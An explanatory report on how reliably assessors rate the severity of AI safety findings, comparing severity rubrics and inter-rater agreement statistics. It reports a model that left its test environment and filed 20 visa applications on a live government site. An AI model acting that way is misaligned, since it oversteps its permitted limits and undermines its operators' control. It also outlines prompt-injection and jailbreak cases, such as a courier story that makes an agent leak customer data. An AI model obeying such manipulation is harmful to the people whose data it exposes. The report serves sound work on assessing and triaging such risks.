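# How consistently assessors rate the severity of AI safety findings

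## What a severity rating is and what depends on it

A severity rating is a judgment of how bad the consequences of a problem are or could be. In AI safety work the problem, or finding, may be a harmful output, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards (a jailbreak), a weakness that an auditor notes, or an incident after release. An assessor, either a person or another model, assigns the finding one of a few ordered levels, often low, medium, high and critical, usually using written criteria called a rubric. The level helps the developer decide how soon to patch the system and whether to hold back a release, pay the person who reported the flaw, or tell a regulator.

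All of this assumes that another competent assessor would have picked the same level, and that the same assessor would pick it again some months later. If ratings don't agree very often, whether a model ships can depend on who was on duty. Studies of AI safety ratings provide some evidence of how often they agree. Software security, where assessors have been scoring flaws for much longer, has a larger record.

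### One finding, from discovery to action

In an invented example, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up orders and send email. A tester writes to it as a stranger, claims to be a courier with an undeliverable parcel, and persuades the agent to email him another customer's name, home address and order history. The record belongs to a dummy account that the tester set up beforehand. A clerk has to approve each outgoing email before it is sent, and approves nearly all of them. Two experienced assessors, Marta and Joel, have to rate the finding.

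Marta and Joel can end up rating different things before either of them opens a rubric. The courier story worked on three of the tester's twenty attempts, and the tester stopped there. Marta reruns it, varies the story, and gets ten records in one message. Joel rates only what the tester found, reasoning that if every assessor extends the findings they receive, no two of them are rating the same thing.

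The tester then wrote a report titled "Agent discloses customer data to unauthorized third party". "Agent emails one test record after repeated prompting" would have been just as accurate, and would probably have led to a lower rating. The report also omits whether the agent can access saved payment cards, so each assessor fills that gap from experience. Marta, who spent years working on payment fraud, assumes the agent can. Joel, a software security engineer, assumes only what the report documents.

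Microsoft publishes a severity rubric for flaws in AI systems that fits this case closely. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions that override the ones it should follow. An injection that lets the attacker extract another user's data is Critical if it needs no user interaction, and Important, one level lower, if somebody has to click. Joel thinks the clerk's click counts, since no mail leaves without it. Marta thinks a click from someone who approves everything is no obstacle, and that the distinction is really about victims whom an attacker has to lure into clicking. The published wording supports either reading. Microsoft's staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit but give this no fixed weight, so one assessor may lower the level because the attack succeeded three times in twenty, while another may not.

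Marta settles on Critical and Joel on Important. Whether the disagreement matters depends on where the thresholds lie. Microsoft gives priority to fixing Critical and Important flaws in its online services, and as of 2024 its bounty program for the Copilot assistant paid only for those two levels. Under rules like these, the disagreement wouldn't affect whether the tester is paid or whether the flaw gets priority. If the two had split between Important and Moderate, the next level down, only the Important rating would have led to a payment and priority for the fix. Even if they agreed on the rating, they might act on it differently. Marta might switch off the agent's email tool tonight, while Joel might leave it running until the patch is ready.

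### Severity, likelihood, risk and urgency

Marta and Joel disagree partly because of the word "severity" itself. Strictly, severity is how bad the consequences are. Likelihood is how probable they are, which for the retailer depends on how many strangers will try the courier story and how often it works. Risk combines the two. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes it as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Urgency is how soon a problem needs attention. A leak that criminals are already exploiting needs attention tonight even if each loss is small, while a catastrophic flaw in a model that nobody can reach until spring can wait for a proper fix.

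Software security separates these, at least formally. The current version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10, has a field for how urgent the provider thinks a flaw is. This field doesn't affect the score, according to CyberDefenders' training guide *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a national database of such flaws. It doesn't assess current threats or any particular organization's situation, so users who want the score to reflect those have to add them.

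Other fields use the word more loosely. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, includes likelihood in severity. In *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's financial controls, the severity of a weak control depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that an accounting error gets through and how large the error could be. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in mid-2026 that includes how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. An assessor trained on either document might well lower the rating of the retailer's finding because the courier story seldom works, while one trained on the strict definition would not. Their ratings would differ even though both had applied their training correctly.

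### Harm observed, harm possible and the failed control

The leak has hurt nobody yet because the tester used a dummy account, so Joel can defend a low severity rating. Marta prefers to rate the worst harm that could plausibly follow. She could argue that a leak of one address might lead to a leak of the whole customer list, which might let a violent ex-partner learn where someone has moved. Even two assessors who have agreed to rate the worst plausible harm may disagree about which of these harms are plausible enough to count.

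Published schemes differ on whether severity should depend on what happened or on what could happen. The PCAOB holds that the severity of a weak control does not depend on whether an error occurred. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, a security vendor's scheme, puts observed evidence ahead of hypothetical worst cases. An older edition of the security controls from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), in CIS's *Create Incident Scoring and Prioritization Schema*, has organizations score incidents on "known or potential impact", which leaves the choice to them. According to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, the US government's scheme for cyber incidents includes both observed activity and potential impact among eight separate inputs, which it then combines into one score and a priority.

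The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that led to harm and an AI hazard as one that plausibly could, so the retailer has a hazard until a real customer's record is disclosed. The OECD reporting form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) covers both in one compulsory field labeled "severity", with the options hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. These options don't form a single scale, because it is unclear whether a serious hazard, which could plausibly kill someone, is more severe than an ordinary incident, which may have caused a minor injury.

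A severity rating can change a lot depending on whether assessors rate the harm that occurred or the harm that was possible. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten AI incidents and variants of them through a procedure for deciding which ones need an international response. In one incident, a platform for AI agents had left a database exposed. On a five-level scale, the harm that occurred was rated 2 to 3, and the harm possible if someone had exploited the flaw was rated 4 to 5. The law can push assessors toward the lower rating. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, developers in most cases have to report an incident only if it caused actual harm.

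Assessors can also easily slip into rating how badly a safeguard failed rather than how much harm resulted, and the two can differ widely. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and, over time, filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them. The incident belongs near the bottom of any scale based on consequences, but it looks much worse as a failure of control, because the model left its test environment and acted on a government system without instruction.

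*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls such events control incidents. It defines them as incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The retailer's leak would not qualify, because a stranger talked the agent into it, and the agencies treat actions that an adversary prompts as instructed. It probably would qualify if the agent had attached the same record to an email to that stranger unprompted. The agencies name both the agent's actions and the degree of impact as factors in severity. They recommend that developers set up severity scoring, and list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. For ordinary software, Microsoft rates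 a flaw that lets someone bypass a security feature as Important by default, and assessors may then adjust the rating.

### Red-teaming, audits and incident triage

Severity ratings of AI systems come mostly from three kinds of work, and the retailer's leak could turn up in any of them.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The tester often gives the first rating, which the developer's security staff then confirm or change. Outside researchers also take part. Anthropic, for example, accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The assessor sees a prompt, a transcript and perhaps a successful rerun. There are seldom real victims, so the rating is based almost entirely on potential harm. It affects the order of fixes, any bounty, and sometimes whether the model stays available. In June 2026, for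 example, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over how severe a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the dispute as still unresolved after the model had gone offline.

An auditor looking at the same leak would examine policies, logs and samples of the safeguard's operation to judge whether it would work in general. The finding might read "approval of outgoing mail is ineffective" and mention the courier story only as evidence. In financial auditing, which offers an analogy, the grade of a deficiency determines who is told about it. The auditor must report a material weakness, the most serious grade, in writing to management and the board's audit committee. Under PCAOB rules, a company with even one material weakness cannot call its financial controls effective. A significant deficiency, the next grade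 down, also goes to the audit committee in writing. For lesser deficiencies, the auditor gives management a written list and tells the committee only that the list has been sent. Auditors must also consider compensating controls, which are other safeguards that might catch what the weak one misses. These count only if they are precise enough to catch an error that matters, so the retailer's clerk would count for little.

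Incident triage begins after something has happened. The raters are on-call engineers, a response team, or officials who sort incoming reports by seriousness and urgency. They work from logs and complaints, and have few of either in the first hours. Suppose a real stranger has used the courier story. On Monday the team knows of one customer whose record leaked, and by Thursday it knows of four thousand. An assessor who rates the incident on Monday and one who rates it on Thursday may differ by two levels and both be correct. The level determines who gets called and, in the CIS scheme, how often the team sends updates. In the procedure that Gomez and colleagues tested, severity helps determine whether to escalate an incident to international coordination, alert other countries, or discard it.

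### Agreement, accuracy and kinds of disagreement

Inter-rater reliability is how much different assessors agree when rating the same findings. Researchers measure it by having several people rate one set of findings independently, and they usually subtract the agreement expected by chance. Intra-rater reliability is how much one assessor agrees with their own earlier ratings, ideally after enough time to have forgotten them. If Joel reads the same report twice and rates the leak Important in March but Moderate in September, he shows poor intra-rater reliability.

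A changed rating counts against the assessor only if nothing else has changed. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would be rated severe on Anthropic's draft scale. Today it would get the lowest level, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the other tools it is compared with have improved.

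A severity rating is valid if it tracks how serious the finding really is. Low reliability limits validity, since Marta and Joel can't both be right about the same leak if they rate it differently. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. A team that rates every finding Medium agrees perfectly, but its ratings are useless. Validity is also hard to check, because a finding with a high rating tends to get fixed, and then nobody learns what it would have done.

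Suppose the retailer's leak deserves Critical by some standard that everyone would accept in hindsight. Five assessors who all rate it Important share a bias, while five who give one Low, one Moderate, one Important and two Criticals show scatter. Comparing assessors' ratings reveals scatter, but it can't reveal a bias they all share, because no rating stands out. Detecting that bias requires a standard from outside the group. Taking the median of several ratings reduces scatter but doesn't correct a shared bias.

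Some disagreements come from mistakes. Joel overlooks a line in the transcript showing that the agent also sent a phone number; Marta points to it, and he revises his rating. Other disagreements remain even when the assessors agree on the facts. Marta holds that exposing a home address is itself a harm to the customer, and Joel holds that harm begins when somebody uses the address. Perset and Aranda allow for such differences between countries, noting that the seriousness of an incident depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. Psychological distress, emotional dependence and violations of dignity raise the same difficulty, and Gomez and colleagues found that existing severity descriptions did not cover them. Microsoft currently assigns no severity level to harmful content such as hate speech and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation.

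Mismatched ratings lower an agreement score whether an assessor misread the transcript or the assessors disagree about what harm means. Training and a clearer report can fix a misreading. But Marta and Joel disagree about whether the address involves harm and how much, and neither would believe in a rating between theirs, so the retailer has to decide which view of harm to use in its rubric.

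## How rating scales turn judgments into a severity level

The retailer's rubric could use direct rating, where Marta and Joel read a description of each level and choose one. Or it could use component scoring, where they answer narrower questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, and a formula turns their answers into a level.

Direct rating is quicker, and Microsoft's *Severity rubric*, a guide for people who model threats to software, mostly works this way. It lists criteria under each of four levels. A threat is Critical if it meets any one of that level's criteria, such as giving the attacker lasting administrator control of a host. If more than one level could fit, assessors pick the highest. They ignore likelihood, because it depends on where the software runs. Rules like these settle some ties, but the assessor still has to decide whether a criterion applies, and a rating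 of "High" alone doesn't show which criterion was met.

With component scoring, Marta and Joel would each record a list of answers, so a third person could see that they disagree only about the clerk's click. But somebody has to choose the questions and the formula in advance, and questions written for software may not suit AI. The bug-bounty company Intigriti uses both forms. According to its *Beyond CVSS*, it scores security findings with CVSS but rates AI safety findings from a severity table, based on the type of harm, the people affected, the real-world exposure and the customer's worst case.

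### From eight answers to a CVSS score

To get a CVSS 3.1 base score, an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw. The list of answers is called a vector. All but one of the answers stand for numbers, which Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, set out along with their meanings:

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Answers and their numbers |
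| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack works at will or takes preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for low and high if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether a user has to take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
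| Scope | Whether the attack can cross a security boundary and affect other resources | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

If scope is unchanged, the calculation has two parts:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

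The CVSS version 3 base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If impact is zero, the score is zero. If scope changes, impact becomes 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15, where L = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A), and C, I and A are the values assigned to the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The sum is also increased by 8% before it is capped and rounded. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10 Critical.

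Marta would describe the retailer's leak as an attack over the network, with low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, unchanged scope and a high loss of confidentiality. Impact is then 3.60 and exploitability 3.89. The sum, 7.48, rounds up to 7.5, which is High. Joel could defend three different answers, each of which lowers the score. He counts the clerk's click as user interaction, which lowers exploitability to 2.84 and the score to 6.5, which is Medium. If he also decides that the attack is complex because the story works three times in twenty, the score is 5.3. If he then calls one leaked record a low loss of confidentiality, the score is 3.1, which is Low.

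In CVSS 3.1, a flaw that exposes data without altering or disabling anything scores at most 8.6, which is below Critical, however sensitive the data is. Microsoft's rubric allows a Critical rating for the same kind of leak, so the choice of scale can change the severity level even when assessors agree on the facts.

Scores for real flaws can move further than this when the answers change. In December 2021, soon after the discovery of Log4Shell, a second flaw in the same logging library received a score of 3.7 (Low) because it seemed to cause only some loss of availability. The security firm Syndis (2021) recorded the original vector and a later one, which scored 9.0 (Critical). The answers about how to exploit the flaw were the same in both, but in the later vector scope was "changed" and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability were all high.

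### How closely the equation follows expert opinion

The CVSS specification doesn't explain why the equation has these constants, or why one term is raised to the 15th power, but the way its maintainers developed the equation partly explains both. In 2014 and 2015 they wrote vectors for a set of real flaws and gave each one a severity label by direct rating. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each vector's score in the range for its label and also score the rest of the 2,592 possible vectors. The mathematicians couldn't find one that fitted every label. According to the specification, the worst miss was 0.5 points outside the intended range.

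The specification doesn't include the data behind that figure, so Mell and colleagues measured the fit again. They had 12 of the maintainers' experts compare pairs of vectors drawn from the 66 that cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. For each pair, an expert judged whether one vector was much less severe, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe than the other. The researchers combined the 12 sets of judgments by a voting procedure, then picked the scoring closest to the official scores from those consistent with the combined judgments.

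The official scores differed from that scoring by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Scores that missed a severity range did so by at most 0.20 points, less than half the figure in the specification. When the researchers left out one expert at a time, the mean difference stayed at 0.13 points, while the maximum difference averaged 0.52.

These errors are small, but the method is lenient because it compares the equation with the most favorable scoring that the experts' judgments allow. The experts also help maintain CVSS, so the result shows that the equation reflects their views, and other people might order the vectors differently. They compared completed vectors, so the result doesn't show whether two assessors would write the same vector for the same flaw, which other researchers have tested. In the retailer's leak, the disagreement over the clerk's click changes the score by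 a full point, nearly eight times the equation's average error.

For CVSS 4.0, the current version, the designers sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and derived the scores from the resulting order instead of from such an equation.

### Averaging in AIVSS

A CVSS score doesn't reflect whether the vulnerable system is an AI agent that plans, remembers and uses tools. The Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the security nonprofit OWASP, adds this. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used version 0.5 to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The formula is:

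AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agent factors) / 2 × threat maturity × mitigation

The assessor scores ten agent factors: autonomy, tool use, memory, dynamic identity, interaction with other agents, non-determinism, self-modification, goal-driven planning, contextual awareness and opacity. Each factor gets 0 if it is absent from the attack, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present, and the assessor adds up the scores. Aviv and colleagues set threat maturity at 0.97, the value for attacks that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has seen in production. They set mitigation at 1, which assumes no defenses are in place.

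In one of the threats, an attacker plants misleading content that the agent reads before the user authorizes a payment. The threat has a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.3, and its agent factors add up to 6.5. Its AIVSS score is therefore (8.3 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97 = 7.2, which is High, since AIVSS uses the same cut-offs as CVSS. Each half-point change in a factor changes the score by about a quarter of a point. If a second assessor judged contextual awareness to be partly rather than fully present, the score would be 6.9, which is Medium.

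Aviv and colleagues average the two numbers so that both count equally and the result stays between 0 and 10. But averaging pulls scores toward the middle. A flaw with a Low CVSS score of 3.5 and the same agent-factor score of 6.5 would be rated 4.9, or Medium. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and no agent factors would get the same rating, even though the flaw itself is no less harmful.

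One threat in the study, in which an attacker reuses a valid payment authorization, has a CVSS score of 8.9, just short of Critical. With agent factors of 4.0, its AIVSS score is 6.3. If several agents can reuse the authorization at once, the factor for interaction between agents rises from 0 to 1, but the AIVSS score rises only to 6.7. A further half-point increase, for example in the factor for tool use, would raise the score to 7.0, which is High. Of the 48 threats, eight reached High in at least one type of deployment.

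A Critical rating is even harder to reach. With threat maturity at 0.97, a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 needs agent factors of at least 8.5 out of 10. Aviv and colleagues count non-determinism only if a model's decision helps the attack succeed, and self-modification only if the agent can change its own code, prompt or settings. A stolen signing key gets no points for either by default. Even with a CVSS score of 10 and full marks on the other eight factors, it would score 8.7, which is below Critical.

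The study also tested whether eight independent raters would reproduce its severity levels. AIVSS has been updated since version 0.5 and was at version 0.8 in mid-2026, when the newsletter Resilient Cyber discussed it in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

### Scales for jailbreaks

Anthropic's draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), applies to techniques that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

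- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. One that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
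- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Because the scores are added, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. But if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. The step from 0 to 1 on that axis is therefore unusually important. If a public technique works at the first try on many tasks, an assessor who sees no capability gain rates it CJS-0, while one who sees a slight gain adds high scores from the other three axes.

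The sum of the axis scores sets a minimum severity level, which assessors can raise if they think the rubric underestimates the risk. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with other open findings. An assessor who thinks the sum is too high can only dispute the axis scores.

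Capability gain also explains why the level of the hypothetical Log4Shell jailbreak falls over time. CJS rates what the jailbroken model adds to the tools that attackers already have. Scanners now detect the flaw, so the gain is 0 and scoring stops at CJS-0. Log4Shell itself had a CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024), and better scanners don't change a CVSS base score because it describes only the flaw.

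An assessor therefore has to decide which tools count as already available. Amazon's researchers used a jailbreak to get Claude Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Their report led to the US export controls of June 2026, which the government lifted at the end of that month. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, so Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no unique capability. But most of the models it named were its own. If a developer's earlier models are part of the baseline, the baseline rises with each release, and the same jailbreak of the next model will score lower. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI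 developers, calls the choice of baseline an open question.

Assessors may also disagree about how much speed matters. As IT Brief New Zealand describes the draft, a jailbreak can also be severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. If a jailbroken model takes a minute to find a flaw that a scanner could find in a week, one assessor may see no capability gain and another a large one.

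A few days before Anthropic outlined its scale, CNAS proposed four axes for the US government to use. Universality and unlocks correspond roughly to breadth and capability gain in CJS, although universality also covers jailbreaks that work across unrelated domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Diffusion combines how easily people can obtain a technique with how easily they can reproduce it, and ranges from techniques limited to a single sophisticated team to prompts that anyone can copy. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in CJS, describes whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes, so two officials could agree on all four and still differ on overall severity.

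Neither proposal has an axis for what the model can reach once it is deployed. Resilient Cyber objects that the same technique is a very different problem in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that controls a company's production systems. The retailer's agent falls between the two.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, also modeled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

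The bounty program 0din relies more on counting. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a technique a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects affected + 0.3 × output quality)

In the published example, a technique works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average output quality of 80%, and scores 6.95. If it had also worked on the third subject, it would have scored 7.95. 0din measures quality with standardized tests that compare the model's output with set criteria, and a technique must reach 70% or 80%, depending on the test, to qualify for a bounty. One test checks how much of the opening chapter of *Harry Potter* the model reproduces, and others cover chemical and biological weapons. The formula gives all subjects the same weight, so it measures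 how well a technique works much better than it measures how bad the consequences would be.

### Which answers an assessor can check

Each scale combines facts that a second assessor could check, by reading the logs or rerunning a test, with answers that need judgment.

| Scale | Mostly observable | Mostly judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS 3.1 | Attack vector, privileges required, usually user interaction | Attack complexity, scope, size of each loss |
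| AIVSS 0.5 | Whether the agent has tools, memory or other agents to work with; whether anyone has used the attack in production | Whether a factor is partly or fully present in the attack, how much existing defenses help, and the judgments in the CVSS score |
| CJS draft | Tasks the technique worked on, number of tries, whether it is public | Capability gain, how easily others would find the technique, whether to raise the level |
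| CNAS axes | Prompts and domains affected, length of conversation or task, whether anyone has published the technique | How dangerous the unlocked content is, who could reproduce the technique, overall severity |
| JEF | Vendors, models and subjects affected; test results | Which models and subjects to test, what the tests should reward |

Even the observable answers depend on how much testing an assessor does. Marta has ten records and Joel has one, so they could give different answers about the size of the loss without either misreading anything. Assessors can also classify the same observed fact differently, as Marta and Joel do with the clerk's click.

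## How agreement between assessors is calculated

Marta and Joel's dispute over one leak doesn't show how often they disagree. To find out, the retailer would have them rate the same batch of findings without conferring, then compare the two lists. Suppose they sort 100 findings into critical and not critical, with this result:

| | Joel: critical | Joel: not critical | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
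| Marta: critical | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Marta: not critical | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of findings that both assessors put in the same category. Here it is 92%, since Marta and Joel both rated 2 of the 100 findings critical and 90 not critical. A third assessor who marked all 100 not critical without reading the reports would agree with Marta on 94 of them, two more than Joel does.

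Other statistics correct for this by subtracting the agreement that assessors would reach by chance. Nobody can observe that amount. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that it comes from a model of how people would assign ratings if they agreed only by chance, and that different models give very different estimates.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa is the most familiar of these statistics. It applies to two assessors who both rate every finding:

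kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Here, Pe is how often Marta and Joel would agree if each kept their own rate of critical ratings but assigned them without looking at the findings. Both would say critical 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time, and both would say not critical 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time, so Pe is 0.8872. Their observed agreement is 3.28 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 11.28, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29.

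A related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, covers three or more assessors if every finding gets the same number of ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, which is 8% here. De is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from the pooled ratings of both assessors. Of the 200 pooled ratings, 12 are critical. Two ratings drawn at random from the pool would differ (2 × 12 × 188) / (200 × 199) = 11.3% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.080/0.113 = 0.29.

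Alpha and kappa match because Marta and Joel call findings critical equally often. If Marta alone had called all eight disputed findings critical, she would have 10 critical ratings and Joel 2. Kappa would rise slightly, to 0.31, because assessors who call findings critical at different rates would agree less often by chance. Alpha would stay at 0.29 because their combined ratings would still include 12 critical ones. Alpha's main advantage is practical, since it suits response teams where nobody rates everything. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, describes software that computes alpha for any number of assessors, with missing ratings, and with different measures of how far apart two ratings are.

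### Gwet's AC1

Kappa's formula estimates chance agreement from every rating, which amounts to assuming that the assessors gave all of them at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports that the statistician Kilem Gwet found this assumption unacceptable. It seems wrong for Marta and Joel, who read the reports and may have been able to dismiss most of the 90 findings easily.

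Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa, but it assumes that assessors guess on only some findings:

Pe = [sum over all levels of π × (1 − π)] / (K − 1)

K is the number of levels, and π is the average share of ratings that a level receives. With two levels, a guess matches half the time. The formula uses how evenly the ratings are spread to estimate the share of findings that involve guessing. This estimate is 100% if half the ratings are critical and 0% if every rating is the same. With 6% critical, it is 22.56%. The ratings match by chance on half of those findings, so Pe is 0.1128 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91.

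So the same table gives a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91. Chance agreement is 88.72% in kappa and 11.28% in AC1. These add up to 100% because, when there are two levels and both assessors use each level at the same rate as the other, the chance agreement in AC1 equals the chance disagreement in kappa. As critical findings become rarer, chance agreement approaches 100% in kappa and zero in AC1. If Marta and Joel had agreed on 46 critical findings and 46 others, and still disagreed on 8, both statistics would be 0.84.

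### Which figure answers a safety question

Statisticians disagree about which of the two is misleading. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call the low kappa a paradox that biases the estimate, and favor AC1. There are cases where kappa is clearly unhelpful. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and kappa was 0.00 for both because nearly all the scores were identical. (If two raters give every item the same score, the formula divides zero by zero, so the second of those zeros really means that kappa is undefined.)

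*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* contrasts Gwet's position with a 2002 paper by Kraemer and colleagues, who held that high reliability is hard to achieve on any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. On this view, Marta and Joel's kappa of 0.29 correctly shows that they can't reliably pick out the few findings that differ from the rest.

One way to compare the statistics is to calculate them for critical ratings assigned at random. If Marta and Joel each picked six of the 100 findings at random and called those critical, they would agree on about 89 findings on average. Kappa would be about 0, while AC1 would be about 0.87, only slightly below the 0.91 for their actual ratings. Gwet could fairly object that nobody rates findings this way, but a safety team needs to know whether the critical ratings are better than random, and AC1 is nearly the same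 in both cases.

For that purpose the table is more useful than either statistic. Marta called six findings critical, and Joel agreed on two of them. Joel also called six critical, and Marta agreed on the same two. When one of them called a finding not critical, the other agreed 90 times out of 94. Neither of these rates requires a model of chance. If only one assessor handles each report, as often happens in triage, the rating depends on who receives it for eight of the ten findings that either would call critical. If the retailer only wants to know how often two assessors would give a routine report the same label, 92% is the right answer.

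Neither rate is precise with so few critical findings. If Marta and Joel had agreed on one more critical finding, and each had rated three findings critical that the other did not, kappa would have been 0.47 instead of 0.29, while AC1 would have risen only from 0.91 to 0.93. Adding serious findings to the test batch would give a steadier estimate, but it would also tend to raise kappa without the assessors getting any better, so the result wouldn't be comparable with kappa from a normal week's reports.

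### The same effect among expert reviewers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms taken from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently. There was no training session beforehand. The scientists' judgments of whether each criticism was correct produced these figures:

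| Who wrote the criticisms | Number | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviewers | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewers | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

Percent agreement and AC1 are nearly the same in both rows, but kappa is almost four times as high for the AI-written criticisms. A rough estimate of how often the scientists agreed that a criticism was incorrect explains the difference. Assuming the first and second scientists called criticisms incorrect equally often, each did so for about 10% of the human-written ones, and the other agreed about only one in five of those. For the AI-written criticisms, each called about 14% incorrect, and the other agreed about just over half of those.

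Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as their main measure because the ratings are so lopsided. That is reasonable for describing agreement across all the criticisms. But AC1 doesn't show that a second assessor disagreed with most rejections of human-written criticisms, which anyone using the verdicts to filter out bad criticisms would need to know.

The choice of statistic can change which judgment looks more reliable. The scientists also rated the significance of each correct criticism on three levels, which is closer to a severity rating than a judgment of correctness is. They gave the same level 59.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.44. For correctness, with human- and AI-written criticisms combined, kappa was 0.28 and AC1 was 0.82. The scientists therefore agreed slightly more about significance than about correctness when measured by kappa, but much less when measured by AC1.

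### Partial credit on ordered levels

Severity scales usually have more than two levels, and the levels have an order. The formulas so far count a split between critical and high as just as bad as one between critical and low. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses instead. The most common version is quadratic:

credit = 1 − [(i − j) / (K − 1)]²

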